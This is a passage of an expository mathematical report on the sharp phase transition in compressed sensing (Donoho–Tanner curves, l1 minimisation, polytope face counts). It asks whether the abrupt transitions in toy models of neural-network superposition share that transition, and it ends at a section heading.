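# The sharp transition in sparse recovery, its universality, and whether toy models of superposition share it

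## What are the two transitions, and why compare them?

Compressed sensing is a field of mathematics and signal processing concerned with recovering a long list of numbers from a much shorter list of measurements. Recovery works when the long list is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. In large problems, there is a sharp limit on the number of nonzero entries. Recovery almost always succeeds slightly below this limit and almost always fails slightly above it.

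In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small neural networks to compress a sparse list through a narrow layer and then rebuild it. These networks also changed abruptly. Depending on how sparse the data were, an entry had a dimension of the narrow layer to itself, shared one, or was not represented. The researchers asked whether this abrupt change is connected to the one in compressed sensing.

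### Recovering a sparse vector

Let x be a vector of N numbers, k of them nonzero. A measurement is a weighted sum of the entries of x, and m measurements form a vector y = Ax, where the measurement matrix A has m rows and N columns. If m is smaller than N, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so some nonzero vector z satisfies Az = 0. Then x + tz fits the measurements for every number t, so the equations have infinitely many solutions and don't determine which one is x.

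Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an example small enough to check by hand. They store amounts of red, green and blue in two dimensions, using three directions at 120° to each other:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]0&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

A dark red, (1/3, 0, 0), and a salmon, (1, 2/3, 2/3), both give y = (1/3, 0). The three columns add up to zero, so z = (1, 1, 1), and every solution has the form (1/3 + t, t, t). Dark red is t = 0 and salmon is t = 2/3. Now suppose we know that no amount is negative and at most two are nonzero. A positive t makes all three amounts nonzero and a negative t makes some of them negative, so only dark red is left. With these restrictions, the code can no longer represent salmon or white, because both have three nonzero amounts.

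If negative amounts are possible, the same y also fits (0, −1/3, −1/3), and uniqueness requires a stricter limit of one nonzero entry. In general, two different vectors with at most k nonzero entries differ by a nonzero vector with at most 2k nonzero entries. If A sends no such difference to zero, y has at most one solution with k or fewer nonzero entries.

Finding that solution is another matter. Trying every possible set of nonzero positions is hopeless even at modest sizes: with N = 200 and k = 20 there are more than 10²⁷ sets. The usual substitute is ℓ1 minimisation, which picks, among all vectors that fit the measurements, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values:

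$$\min_x \sum_i |x_i| \quad\text{subject to}\quad Ax=y$$

This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. For dark red, the sum is |1/3 + t| + 2|t|, which is smallest at t = 0, so the method returns the right answer. For an equal mix of red and green, (1/3, 1/3, 0), it returns (0, 0, −1/3), which fits the same measurements with a sum of 1/3 instead of 2/3. Forbidding negative entries gives the correct answer in this case. Without that constraint, ℓ1 minimisation still recovers (1/3, −1/3, 0) correctly. With this matrix and k = 2, it recovers vectors whose two nonzero entries have opposite signs but not those whose entries have the same sign, so it succeeds for half of the sign patterns.

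The sharp transition is an abrupt change in this success rate that appears in large problems. Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, plot the success rate on a plane with two ratios as axes. The undersampling ratio δ = m/N is the number of measurements per entry, and the sparsity ratio ρ = k/m is the number of nonzero entries per measurement. (The colour example has δ = 2/3, with ρ = 1/2 for one colour and ρ = 1 for two.) If the entries of A are independent Gaussian random numbers and N grows while δ and ρ stay fixed, the success rate tends to 1 below a certain curve and to 0 above it. This is called the Donoho–Tanner curve, and the next section gives its exact position. Signed vectors have one curve and nonnegative vectors have a higher one, as one would expect from the red and green mix.

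In one of their experiments, x had N = 200 entries and the measurements were randomly chosen Fourier coefficients, which have no visible connection to Gaussian random numbers. The line of 50% success still ran roughly along the curve. Donoho and Tanner call this agreement between matrix ensembles (rules for drawing random matrices) universality. They point out that the word means something weaker in statistical physics, where the location of a transition may move as long as its structure stays the same. Here the location stays the same too. A comparison with neural networks is tempting in large part because, if the boundary depends so little on where the matrix came from, perhaps a matrix that a network has learned has the same boundary.

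### Squeezing features through a narrow layer

In research on the inner workings of neural networks, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a floppy ear in a photograph or a reference to a particular person in a text. There is fair evidence that many features correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, which represent words as vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

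Suppose a layer has m dimensions and feature i has the direction W_i. When several features are active with strengths x_i, the layer holds the sum of the x_iW_i, which is Wx if W is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. This is the same operation as taking measurements of x, with W as the measurement matrix.

A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually orthogonal directions, yet a language model plausibly benefits from features for far more people, places and topics than it has neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that networks use overlapping directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. The hypothesis is hard to check in a real network because nobody has a list of the true features, so Elhage and colleagues built a toy model whose features are known from the start.

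Its input is a vector x of N features. Each is zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1, so p is the density of the data. The network compresses x to m numbers and then rebuilds it with the same matrix turned on its side:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the others alone, and b is a vector of adjustable offsets, the biases. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

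$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

where the importance I_i sets how much an error on feature i costs. Writing out the readout of one feature, before the ReLU, shows where the difficulty lies:

$$\|W_i\|^2x_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j+b_i$$

The first term is the signal. The sum is interference, a false signal from every other active feature whose direction is not orthogonal to W_i.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of the three colour directions with the biases set to zero. If one feature is active with strength t, the readouts are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero, so the network recovers the input exactly, even though it stores three features in two dimensions. If all three features are equally active, h is zero, just as it is for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the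 two inputs apart. If two features are active at strength 1, the readouts are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the network identifies the right features but gives them half their strength. Sparsity makes this error tolerable because inputs with two active features are rare. For small p, exactly one feature is active with probability about 3p and exactly two with probability about 3p², so when p is 1%, two active features are about a hundred times rarer than one.

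Without the ReLU, overlapping directions never help, and the trained network keeps only the m most important features. With the ReLU, a feature can have one of three outcomes. The network may not represent it, in which case its direction shrinks to zero length and the bias outputs the feature's average value. It may get a dedicated dimension, a direction orthogonal to those of all other features. Or its direction may overlap those of other features. Elhage and colleagues show all three outcomes with five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. On dense data, the two most important features get dedicated dimensions and the other three are not represented. At p = 0.2, the network represents the four most important features as two pairs of opposite directions and leaves out the fifth. At p = 0.1, it represents all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

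The change from one outcome to another looks sudden, and the paper plots it with density on one axis and relative importance on the other.

### Letters

Papers on sparse recovery and superposition use the same few letters for different things, as Shi and colleagues warn. The most confusing is n, which is the number of measurements in Donoho and Tanner's paper but the number of features in most papers on superposition. The table also covers *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), in which Guo, Liu and Gore train the toy model with as many as 10,000 equally important features. From here on, this report uses the letters in the table's top row, whatever the source uses.

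| | Features or entries | Measurements or hidden dimensions | Active entries | Probability of being active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used here | N | m | k | p |
| Donoho and Tanner | N | n | k | none |
| Elhage and colleagues | n | m | k | 1 − S |
| Guo and colleagues | n | m | E (mean Ē) | p |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues | n | d | k | p |
| Shi and colleagues | d | m | k | p |

Since k is about pN, a toy model has a place on Donoho and Tanner's plane, at δ = m/N and ρ ≈ pN/m.

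### The question as Elhage and colleagues put it

In their discussion of related work, Elhage and colleagues compare the sharp boundary in compressed sensing with the one in their toy models. They saw no immediate way to connect the two, because the compressed sensing boundary concerns recovery of the entire vector, while theirs concerns how the model treats a single feature. They still found the parallel "suspicious" and listed the possible connection as an open question.

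Recovering a whole vector is much harder than recovering one of its entries. Suppose a decoder reads each active feature correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. With 50 active features, it gets the whole vector right about 60% of the time, and with 500, less than 1% of the time. A network can therefore score well on the loss it was trained on and still fail almost every test of exact recovery.

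The term "phase change" also has two meanings here, according to the paper's footnotes. For the toy model it means any discontinuous change, and the phase diagrams come from networks with two or three features. In compressed sensing, the success rate jumps only in the limit of large dimensions, and at any finite size it falls quickly but smoothly.

Elhage and colleagues name four further differences between their model and compressed sensing. One is that compressed sensing may decode with an optimisation of any length, whereas the toy model's decoder is a single linear map followed by a ReLU. In the colour example, when red and green have equal strength, ℓ1 minimisation with nonnegative entries returns the exact vector, while the ReLU readout above returns both colours at half strength.

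They also point out that compressed sensing measures sparsity as a count k, while the toy model uses a probability p. This difference matters less as N grows. With N = 10,000 and p = 0.005, the number of active features is 50, give or take 7. With N = 3, anywhere from none to all of the features can be active, so a single value of ρ describes the data poorly.

The matrix is a more serious problem. Recovery theorems require A to be "incoherent", which roughly means that it treats all sparse vectors alike. The toy model learns its matrix, and often drops many features so that the others are easier to read. A dropped feature's column is all zeros, so no decoder can recover its value. The Donoho–Tanner curve therefore marks where a given decoder stops working on a given kind of matrix, while the toy model's boundary marks where a different matrix begins to give the lowest loss on the data.

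The last difference is that the toy model weights each feature by its importance I_i, so it can trade accuracy on unimportant features for accuracy on important ones, while ℓ1 minimisation weights every entry equally. This difference is easy to remove by setting every I_i to the same value, as Elhage and colleagues did in some experiments and Guo and colleagues did in all of theirs.

The answer matters in practice. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of a network's features would help show that the network lacks some dangerous behaviour. They proposed using compressed sensing to separate a layer's activity into features once the feature directions are known, and the recovery boundary would show when this can work. The same theory limits how many features a layer can hold. Compressed sensing has stronger decoders than the toy model, so any width too small for them is also too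 small for the toy model.

*Toy Models of Superposition* derives one such limit, that m must be at least a constant times k log(N/k). With k = pN, this is a constant times Np log(1/p). At a fixed density, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the width, while reducing p from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the required width by a factor of about 6.7. The proof assumes that W roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors, so it does not cover networks that have dropped a feature. It also leaves the constant unknown, so it shows how the required width grows but not where the boundary lies on the plane of δ and ρ.

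## How sparse must a vector be for ℓ1 minimisation to recover it?

With half as many measurements as entries, ℓ1 minimisation recovers a typical signed vector if it has fewer than about 0.386 nonzero entries per measurement. For a vector of 1,000 entries and 500 measurements, the limit is about 193 nonzero entries. If no entry can be negative and the method enforces this, the limit rises to about 279.

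An experiment can trace the boundary. N and m are held fixed, which also fixes δ. Each trial puts random numbers in k random positions of x, draws a random matrix A, and gives a linear-programming solver A and y but not x. The trial succeeds if the solver's answer agrees with x to six digits. As k increases, the fraction of successes over many trials falls from near 1 to near 0, and the value of k/m where it crosses one half gives one point of the boundary. Repeating this for other values of δ gives the rest.

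Donoho and Tanner did this at N = 1,600 for nine values of m between 160 and 1,440, with at least 200 random problems for each pair of m and k. In *How little data is enough?* (2018), a study of X-ray scanning, Jørgensen and Sidky repeated the experiment with Gaussian matrices and images of 3,228 pixels. Their diagram took 83,200 reconstructions, and its 50% line fell on the theoretical curve.

### The two curves

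These are some points on the Donoho–Tanner curves, with the corresponding counts for N = 1,000:

| δ | m | ρ, signed | k, signed | ρ, nonnegative | k, nonnegative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.189 | 19 | 0.241 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 0.267 | 67 | 0.365 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.386 | 193 | 0.558 | 279 |
| 0.75 | 750 | 0.534 | 400 | 0.766 | 574 |

Both curves rise from 0 at δ = 0 to 1 at δ = 1, so adding measurements also increases the number of nonzero entries that each measurement supports. Increasing the number of measurements fivefold, from 100 to 500, raises the signed limit tenfold.

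Knowing the signs of the entries helps because it rules out some of the other solutions. ℓ1 minimisation fails when some other solution x + z, with Az = 0, has a sum of absolute values no larger than that of x. If entries can't be negative, z must be nonnegative wherever x is zero, which is most entries when x is sparse. In the colour example, ℓ1 minimisation returned a negative amount of blue instead of the equal mix of red and green, and the constraint forbids that solution. The toy model's features are never negative, so the nonnegative curve is the natural one to compare it with.

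### A formula for the curves

The original expressions for the curves come from combinatorial geometry and are long. A much shorter formula is due to Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009), in *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*:

$$\rho(\delta)=\max_{\tau\ge 0}\frac{1-\kappa\,g(\tau)/\delta}{1+\tau^2-\kappa\,g(\tau)},\qquad g(\tau)=(1+\tau^2)\,\Phi(-\tau)-\tau\,\varphi(\tau)$$

Here φ is the standard normal density, Φ(−τ) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −τ, and κ is 2 for signed vectors and 1 for nonnegative ones.

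Readers can check the values with a pocket calculator. For signed vectors at δ = 0.5, the best τ is about 0.88. Then Φ(−τ) = 0.1894 and φ(τ) = 0.2709, so g = 0.0978. The numerator is 1 − 4g = 0.609, the denominator is 1.774 − 2g = 1.579, and the ratio is 0.386. For nonnegative vectors at the same δ, the best τ is about 0.51, where g = 0.206 and the ratio is 0.589/1.054 = 0.558.

The formula comes from an analysis of a different recovery method, approximate message passing, which improves a guess at x in rounds. In each round the method has a noisy reading of every entry. The noise comes from the errors in all the other entries and behaves like Gaussian noise. The method reduces it by soft thresholding, which sets a reading to zero if it lies within τ of zero and otherwise moves it towards zero by τ.

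Take the noise to have variance 1. If an entry is really zero, an error arises only when the noise goes past the threshold. The mean squared error from one side is g(τ), and κ counts the sides, because a signed entry can go wrong in both directions and a nonnegative one only upwards. If an entry is well away from zero, its mean squared error is 1 + τ², of which 1 comes from the noise and τ² from the shift. The average over all N entries is then

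$$\frac kN(1+\tau^2)+\Bigl(1-\frac kN\Bigr)\kappa\,g(\tau)$$

These errors cause the interference in the next round. Since there are only m measurements for N entries, the variance of the new interference is N/m times the average squared error. The errors therefore shrink from round to round if the average above is less than m/N, and recovery becomes impossible for this method when no choice of τ achieves that. The boundary lies at

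$$\frac mN=\min_{\tau\ge 0}\Bigl[\frac kN(1+\tau^2)+\Bigl(1-\frac kN\Bigr)\kappa\,g(\tau)\Bigr]$$

and solving this for k/m gives the formula for ρ(δ). The second version is handy for toy models, because k/N is about p, so it gives the smallest width directly from the density. Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari (2013), in *Accurate Prediction of Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing*, draw their diagrams this way, with k/N on one axis and m/N on the other. Success then lies above the curve instead of below it.

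None of this proves anything about ℓ1 minimisation. In 2009 the evidence for using the formula there was its agreement with the geometric curves to numerical precision and a proof that the two agree in the limit of small δ. *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs* (2010) later made the round-by-round analysis rigorous, and *Living on the edge* (Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues, 2013) analysed the ℓ1 boundary itself, using a method covered in the next section.

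### The sizes of the nonzero entries do not matter

Whether ℓ1 minimisation recovers a vector depends on the positions and signs of its nonzero entries, but not on their sizes. The colour matrix shows why. Suppose the true amounts are a of red and b of green, both positive. Every solution has the form (a + t, b + t, t), and for small t the sum of absolute values is a + b + 2t + |t|. A small negative t lowers this sum, whatever a and b are, so recovery always fails. If the amount of green is −b instead, the sum for small t is a + b + |t|, which is smallest at t = 0, so recovery succeeds for any positive a and b.

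The same argument works for any matrix. A small step from x in the direction z changes the sum of absolute values at the rate

$$\sum_{x_i\neq 0}\operatorname{sign}(x_i)\,z_i+\sum_{x_i=0}|z_i|$$

which does not contain the size of any x_i. Small steps are enough to decide the matter because the sum of absolute values is convex: if no small step lowers it, no large step does.

The Donoho–Tanner curves therefore apply equally to vectors of ones and to vectors whose entries range over many orders of magnitude, provided the measurements are exact. Donoho and Tanner warn that other recovery methods don't share this property in general. Approximate message passing seems to come close. Donoho and colleagues ran it on signed vectors with N = 2,000, drawing the nonzero entries from four distributions: plus or minus one, uniform, Gaussian and Cauchy (which occasionally produces enormous values). The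 four success curves looked much the same.

The toy model is different, because its loss squares the errors. Large entries count for more there than small ones.

### Very sparse vectors

Superposition is most interesting when N is much larger than m, which is the left edge of the diagram. Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, proved that both curves approach 1/(2 ln(1/δ)) as δ goes to 0. In terms of measurements,

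$$m\approx 2k\ln(N/m)$$

ℓ1 minimisation can recover a sufficiently sparse vector however small δ is. The guarantee below the curve also holds when N grows much faster than m, so long as ln N remains small compared with m.

In the earlier example of 10,000 features with p = 0.005, k is about 50. The limiting formula gives m ≈ 339, while the full formula gives 354 for signed vectors and 307 for nonnegative ones, so the approximation is already decent.

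The rougher rule from the previous section, m ≥ C k log(N/k), has N/k inside the logarithm instead of N/m. The two rules agree to leading order if C = 2 and the logarithm is natural, because ln(N/k) exceeds ln(N/m) by only ln(m/k), which grows far more slowly. But they agree closely only when N/k is very large. In this example, the rougher rule with C = 2 gives 530 measurements, about 50% more than the signed vector needs.

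Knowing the signs also helps less as δ shrinks. The nonnegative limit on k is 45% higher than the signed one at δ = 0.5, 27% higher at δ = 0.1 and 15% higher at δ = 0.01. Without the signs, a zero entry can be wrongly recovered as either positive or negative, instead of only positive, but this factor of two matters little inside the logarithm of a large number.

### Typical vectors and all vectors

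Everything so far concerns a typical sparse vector, and the limit for it is the weak threshold. One can ask for more, namely that a single matrix A should allow the recovery of every vector with k nonzero entries. The limit for this is the strong threshold, and it is much lower. The 2005 paper by Donoho and Tanner gives these values at δ = 0.5:

| | Weak threshold | Strong threshold | k for m = 500, weak | k for m = 500, strong |
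|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 0.385 | 0.089 | 192 | 44 |
| Nonnegative | 0.558 | 0.134 | 279 | 66 |

(The paper's signed weak value, 0.3848, is slightly below the 0.3857 from the formula above. The difference is about half an entry out of 500.)

With 100 nonzero entries, then, a Gaussian matrix of this shape almost certainly fails to recover some signed vectors, but a random test would almost certainly miss them. The colour matrix has the same gap on a smaller scale, since it recovers every signed vector with one nonzero entry but only half of the sign patterns with two.

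The gap between the weak and strong thresholds remains even as m approaches N. The weak curves rise to 1, while the strong curves level off at about 0.17 for signed vectors and 0.37 for nonnegative ones. The two thresholds are closer at the sparse end, where their ratio tends to e, about 2.7.

The strong threshold applies when an opponent can choose x after seeing A, as in Donoho and Tanner's example of someone deliberately corrupting a transmission. A toy model's loss is an average over random inputs, so the weak threshold is the fair comparison. The difference between the two thresholds also explains why many recovery theorems look pessimistic next to experiments. Theorems that assume A roughly preserves the lengths of all sparse vectors give guarantees of the strong kind. Donoho and Tanner report in *Precise Undersampling Theorems* that even the best such bounds for Gaussian matrices lay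 substantially below the strong curve.

### How sharp is the boundary at finite size?

At finite N the success rate falls from 1 to 0 across a transition zone, whose width Donoho and Tanner measured in their experiments with Gaussian matrices. They took the distance in ρ between 90% and 10% success and divided it by 2.56, the corresponding distance on a standard normal curve, so that the width w acts like a standard deviation. For signed vectors at δ = 0.4, their measurements work out as follows:

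| N | m | √N · w | w | Fall from 90% to 10%, in ρ | The same, in nonzero entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 0.653 | 0.046 | 0.118 | 9 |
| 400 | 160 | 0.646 | 0.032 | 0.083 | 13 |
| 1,600 | 640 | 0.624 | 0.016 | 0.040 | 26 |

The product √N · w hardly changes, so the width w shrinks as N^(−1/2), and quadrupling the number of entries halves it. At the other values of δ in the study, from 0.2 to 0.8, the product stayed between 0.62 and 0.73. The zone's width measured in nonzero entries increases with N, but more slowly than N itself.

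The centre of the zone also moves, but much less. At N = 200, the 50% point was between 0.004 and 0.011 above the limiting curve, and at N = 1,600 it was less than 0.002 above it. This offset shrinks roughly as 1/N.

Within the zone, the success rate follows a normal curve fairly well:

$$\text{success rate}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho(\delta)-k/m}{w}\right)$$

*Precise Undersampling Theorems* gives an example with N = 1,600, m = 481 random Fourier measurements and k = 128 nonzero entries. The signed curve puts the limit at 140 nonzero entries, and the measured width at δ = 0.3 is about 8 entries, so the example is 1.5 widths below the boundary. The normal curve gives a success rate of 93% there, compared with 95.5% in the experiments.

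Proven guarantees at finite size cover far fewer nonzero entries than measurements suggest can be recovered. For N = 1,000 and m = 500, a bound in the same paper guarantees 99% success for signed vectors with up to about 74 nonzero entries. The measured transition widths suggest that the success rate stays above 99% up to about 169.

For very small networks, the boundary hardly exists. If the same scaling held down to N = 5, w would be about 0.3, and the transition zone would cover most of the diagram. In large toy models, the random number of active features also blurs the boundary. This number varies by about 7 either way in the example with 10,000 features. In Donoho and Tanner's experiments with a similar number of measurements (m = 320, N = 1,600), the width was about 5 nonzero entries. The random count therefore probably blurs the boundary at least as much as the finite size does.

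## Why is the recovery boundary sharp?

In a problem with N entries, the recovery boundary is at a number of nonzero entries proportional to N, and the success rate falls from near 1 to near 0 over a range of about √N nonzero entries. Similarly, the number of heads in N coin tosses varies by about √N around N/2, so the proportion of heads becomes more predictable as N grows. Two proofs trace the recovery boundary to a random count of this kind. Donoho and Tanner count the faces that a high-dimensional solid loses when a random matrix flattens it. Amelunxen and colleagues measure the size of a cone of directions. Both proofs assume that the entries of A are independent and Gaussian.

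### Recovery as a question about shadows

The vectors whose entries have absolute values summing to at most 1 form a solid called the cross-polytope, written C here. For N = 2 it is a square standing on one corner, and for N = 3 it is an octahedron. C has 2N corners, which are the vectors with a single nonzero entry of 1 or −1.

Rescaling x does not affect recovery, so we can assume the absolute values of its entries sum to 1. If x has k nonzero entries, it is a weighted average of k corners and lies on the flat face between them. This face has dimension k − 1, so it is a corner for k = 1, an edge for k = 2 and a triangle for k = 3. There are 2ᵏ·(N choose k) such faces, one for each choice of positions and signs of the nonzero entries.

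Multiplying every point of C by A gives a polytope AC in m dimensions, which one can think of as a shadow of C. Some faces of C remain faces of AC, and the others end up in its interior. ℓ1 minimisation recovers x if and only if the face containing x remains a face of AC.

Suppose first that the face lands in the interior of the shadow. Then the shadow also contains (1 + ε)y for some small ε > 0, so some vector u in C satisfies Au = (1 + ε)y. The vector u/(1 + ε) fits the measurements with a smaller sum than x, so recovery fails. Now suppose the face survives. Some hyperplane touches the shadow only at that face, so any vector that fits the measurements with a sum of at most 1 must be a weighted average of the same k corners. Unless the columns of A are in some special position, x is the only such average that A maps to y, so recovery succeeds.

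The colour matrix from the first section illustrates this with an octahedron. The matrix's null space is the line through (1, 1, 1), which passes through the centres of two opposite triangles, the all-positive one and the all-negative one. Seen along this line, the octahedron's outline is a regular hexagon. All six corners lie on the outline, so the matrix recovers every vector with one nonzero entry. Six of the twelve edges form the outline, and each of these joins a positive corner to a negative one. The other six belong to the front and back triangles. They join corners of the same sign and cross the inside of the hexagon, so the matrix recovers two colours only if their signs differ.

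For a given A and a vector with random positions and signs, it follows that

$$\text{success rate}=\frac{f_{k-1}(AC)}{f_{k-1}(C)}$$

where f_j is the number of j-dimensional faces. The colour matrix gives 6/6 for k = 1 and 6/12 for k = 2. (The 2009 review by Donoho and Tanner has f_k in place of f_{k−1}, which would give 6/12 for k = 1. The index is right in their 2005 paper, and the slip makes no difference in large problems.)

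For nonnegative vectors, the simplex T replaces the cross-polytope. T is the set of nonnegative vectors whose entries sum to 1, and its N corners are the vectors with a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere. It is a triangle for N = 3 and a tetrahedron for N = 4. Its shadow AT is the smallest convex shape containing the columns of A. For the colour matrix, the shadow of the triangle is also a triangle, so all three edges survive and any mix of two colours is recoverable. With four entries and two measurements, the shadow of the tetrahedron may be a quadrilateral. Then four of the tetrahedron's six edges survive, and the other two become the quadrilateral's diagonals, which correspond to the pairs that the method gets wrong.

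In these examples the origin lies inside the shadow. If it lies outside, the faces on the side facing the origin also fail, because a nonnegative vector with a smaller sum can fit the same measurements. This does not change the limiting curve.

### How many faces disappear?

A formula due to Affentranger and Schneider, and to Vershik and Sporyshev, gives the expected number of lost faces when the projection is onto a random m-dimensional subspace:

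$$\mathbb E\,[\text{faces lost}]=2\sum_{\ell=m+1,\,m+3,\dots}\;\sum_F\;\sum_{G\supseteq F}\beta(F,G)\,\alpha(G,C)$$

Here F runs over the (k−1)-dimensional faces, and G over the ℓ-dimensional faces that contain F, including C itself when ℓ = N. The internal angle β(F, G) is the fraction of directions at F, within the space G spans, that lead into G. If F is an edge of the octahedron and G is the whole octahedron, β(F, G) is the angle between the two triangles that meet at that edge, 109.5°, divided by 360°, which is 0.304.

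The external angle α(G, C) is the fraction of directions perpendicular to G in which no part of C reaches farther than G. *Angles of Random Simplices and Face Numbers of Random Polytopes* (2019) notes that the outward directions at the corners of a polytope together fill the whole space, so the external angles of the octahedron's six corners add up to 1, and each is 1/6. The external angle of C itself is 1.

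For the octahedron, m = 2 and only ℓ = 3 contributes, so a random shadow loses 2 × 12 × 0.304 = 7.3 of the 12 edges on average and keeps 4.7. A typical shadow is either a quadrilateral or a hexagon, so an average of 4.7 edges means that about 35% of shadows are hexagons. A random 2 × 3 Gaussian matrix therefore recovers a signed vector with one nonzero entry 78% of the time and one with two nonzero entries 39% of the time, so the recovery boundary is not yet sharp in three dimensions. The colour matrix does better than average, at 100% and 50%.

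Applying a Gaussian matrix is equivalent to projecting onto a uniformly random m-dimensional subspace and then applying an invertible linear map. The linear map distorts the projected polytope but preserves its faces, so the Gaussian assumption matters because it makes the subspace uniformly random.

### Exponential growth against exponential decay

All faces F of a given dimension look alike, so dividing the formula by their number gives the fraction lost:

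$$2\sum_{\ell}\;(\text{number of }G\text{ containing }F)\times\beta(F,G)\times\alpha(G,C)$$

For ℓ < N, the number of faces G is 2^(ℓ+1−k)·(N−k choose ℓ+1−k), because choosing G means choosing ℓ + 1 − k further positions and their signs. This number grows exponentially with N.

The angles shrink exponentially as the dimension grows. *Angles of orthocentric simplices* (2025) includes a simple example, a simplex with one corner at the origin and one on each coordinate axis. At any face that contains the origin, the internal and external angles are both 1/2 raised to the dimension of the simplex minus the dimension of the face. For example, one eighth of the directions from the corner of a room lead into the room, and each further dimension halves that fraction.

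The angles of the cross-polytope have no formula as simple as that, but the external one reduces to a single integral. No part of C reaches farther than G in the direction w if the entries of w at the ℓ + 1 positions of G have a common size t and the signs of G, and no other entry is larger than t in size. This leads to

$$\alpha(G,C)=\sqrt{\frac{\ell+1}{2\pi}}\int_0^\infty e^{-(\ell+1)t^2/2}\,\bigl[1-2\Phi(-t)\bigr]^{N-\ell-1}\,dt$$

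When N is large and ℓ is a fixed fraction of it, the integrand is tiny except near a peak at one value of t, and the height of that peak determines how fast the angle shrinks. For ℓ = N/2, the peak is at t = 0.877 and the angle shrinks like e^(−0.432N). Donoho and Tanner handle the internal angle similarly, by writing it as the probability density of a sum of random variables.

The table shows how the factors balance for signed vectors at δ = 0.5, in the term with ℓ ≈ m. Each number is a growth rate c, meaning the quantity scales as e^(cN), up to factors polynomial in N.

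| ρ | Faces G containing F | Internal angle | External angle | Fraction of faces lost | All faces F | Number of faces lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.089 | +0.977 | −0.759 | −0.432 | −0.214 | +0.214 | 0 |
| 0.300 | +0.818 | −0.397 | −0.432 | −0.010 | +0.527 | +0.516 |
| 0.386 | +0.749 | −0.317 | −0.432 | 0 | +0.624 | +0.624 |

As ρ increases, there are fewer faces G to choose from, but the internal angle shrinks less quickly, and the second effect is stronger. The net rate for the fraction of faces lost therefore rises, reaching zero at ρ = 0.386, on the Donoho–Tanner curve. While the rate is negative, the fraction vanishes exponentially.

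The rate for the fraction never becomes positive, because a fraction cannot exceed 1. At the boundary, about √N neighbouring terms of the sum each have size about 1/√N, and together they account for a fixed share of the faces. For larger ρ, the largest terms have ℓ well above m.

The last column does change sign at ρ = 0.089, the strong threshold, below which the expected number of lost faces tends to zero. Between the two thresholds, the shadow loses an enormous number of faces, but they are a negligible share of the total. With N = 1,000, m = 500 and k = 150, the cross-polytope has about 10²²⁷ faces of the right dimension. A typical shadow loses more than 10²²⁰ of them, but fewer than one in 10,000.

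The calculation also gives the curve in closed form. On the boundary, the integral for the external angle and the one behind the internal angle are governed by the same number τ, and this yields

$$\rho=1-\frac{\tau\,\Phi(-\tau)}{\varphi(\tau)},\qquad\text{where}\quad \delta\,\tau\,\bigl[1-2\Phi(-\tau)\bigr]=2(1-\delta)\,\varphi(\tau)$$

At δ = 0.5, τ is 0.877 and ρ is 0.386. A few lines of algebra show that τ is the best soft threshold from the previous section, so the geometric curve and the message-passing formula agree exactly.

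For Gaussian matrices, Donoho and Tanner state the theorem that, as N grows with δ and ρ fixed, the ratio of face counts tends to 1 below the curve and to 0 above it. The same theorem holds for the simplex, with its own curve.

The proof of this statement was weaker above the curve than below it. Below the curve, the angle sum shows that almost all faces survive. Above it, the 2005 paper shows only that the shadow loses some fixed fraction of the faces, which is compatible with a success rate of, say, 60%. Amelunxen and colleagues point out this gap and close it with their own method.

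### A cloud in which every point is on the surface

The same theorem has a counterintuitive consequence for random points. The N columns of a Gaussian matrix are N random points in m dimensions, and AT is their convex hull. In the plane, only about a dozen of 1,000 Gaussian points are vertices of their hull. In any fixed dimension m, the number of vertices grows only like (ln N)^((m−1)/2).

In 500 dimensions, all 1,000 points are corners of the hull. The segment between any two of them runs along the surface instead of through the interior. The nonnegative curve at δ = 0.5 implies that a typical group of up to about 279 points spans a face of the hull. The strong threshold implies that, almost certainly, every group of up to about 66 points spans a face.

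A rough calculation makes this more plausible. The inner product of one of the points with itself is about 500. Its inner product with another point is random, with a typical size of √500, or about 22, and the largest of the 999 such numbers is around 72. A hyperplane perpendicular to the point's own direction therefore separates it from all the others by a wide margin. For a group of k points, take their sum as the direction. The inner product of this sum with each member is still around 500, but its inner product with a point outside the group has a typical size of about √(500k). As k grows, some outside point eventually has as large an inner product as the members do, and this hyperplane no longer separates the group. Other hyperplanes may still separate it, which is why the true limit is much higher than this estimate suggests.

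Geometers call a polytope k-neighbourly if every k of its corners span a face, though some authors require this of every k + 1 corners. David Gale introduced the idea in the 1950s. In three dimensions, the tetrahedron is the only polytope with an edge between every pair of corners, but in high dimensions a random polytope is almost always k-neighbourly for quite large k.

For the cross-polytope, the definition leaves out groups that contain a corner and its opposite, since no vector has an entry that is both positive and negative. Donoho and Tanner use the fact that ℓ1 minimisation recovers every vector with k nonzero entries if and only if the shadow keeps all 2N corners and is neighbourly in this sense. The hexagon is neighbourly for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

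### Directions that lower the sum

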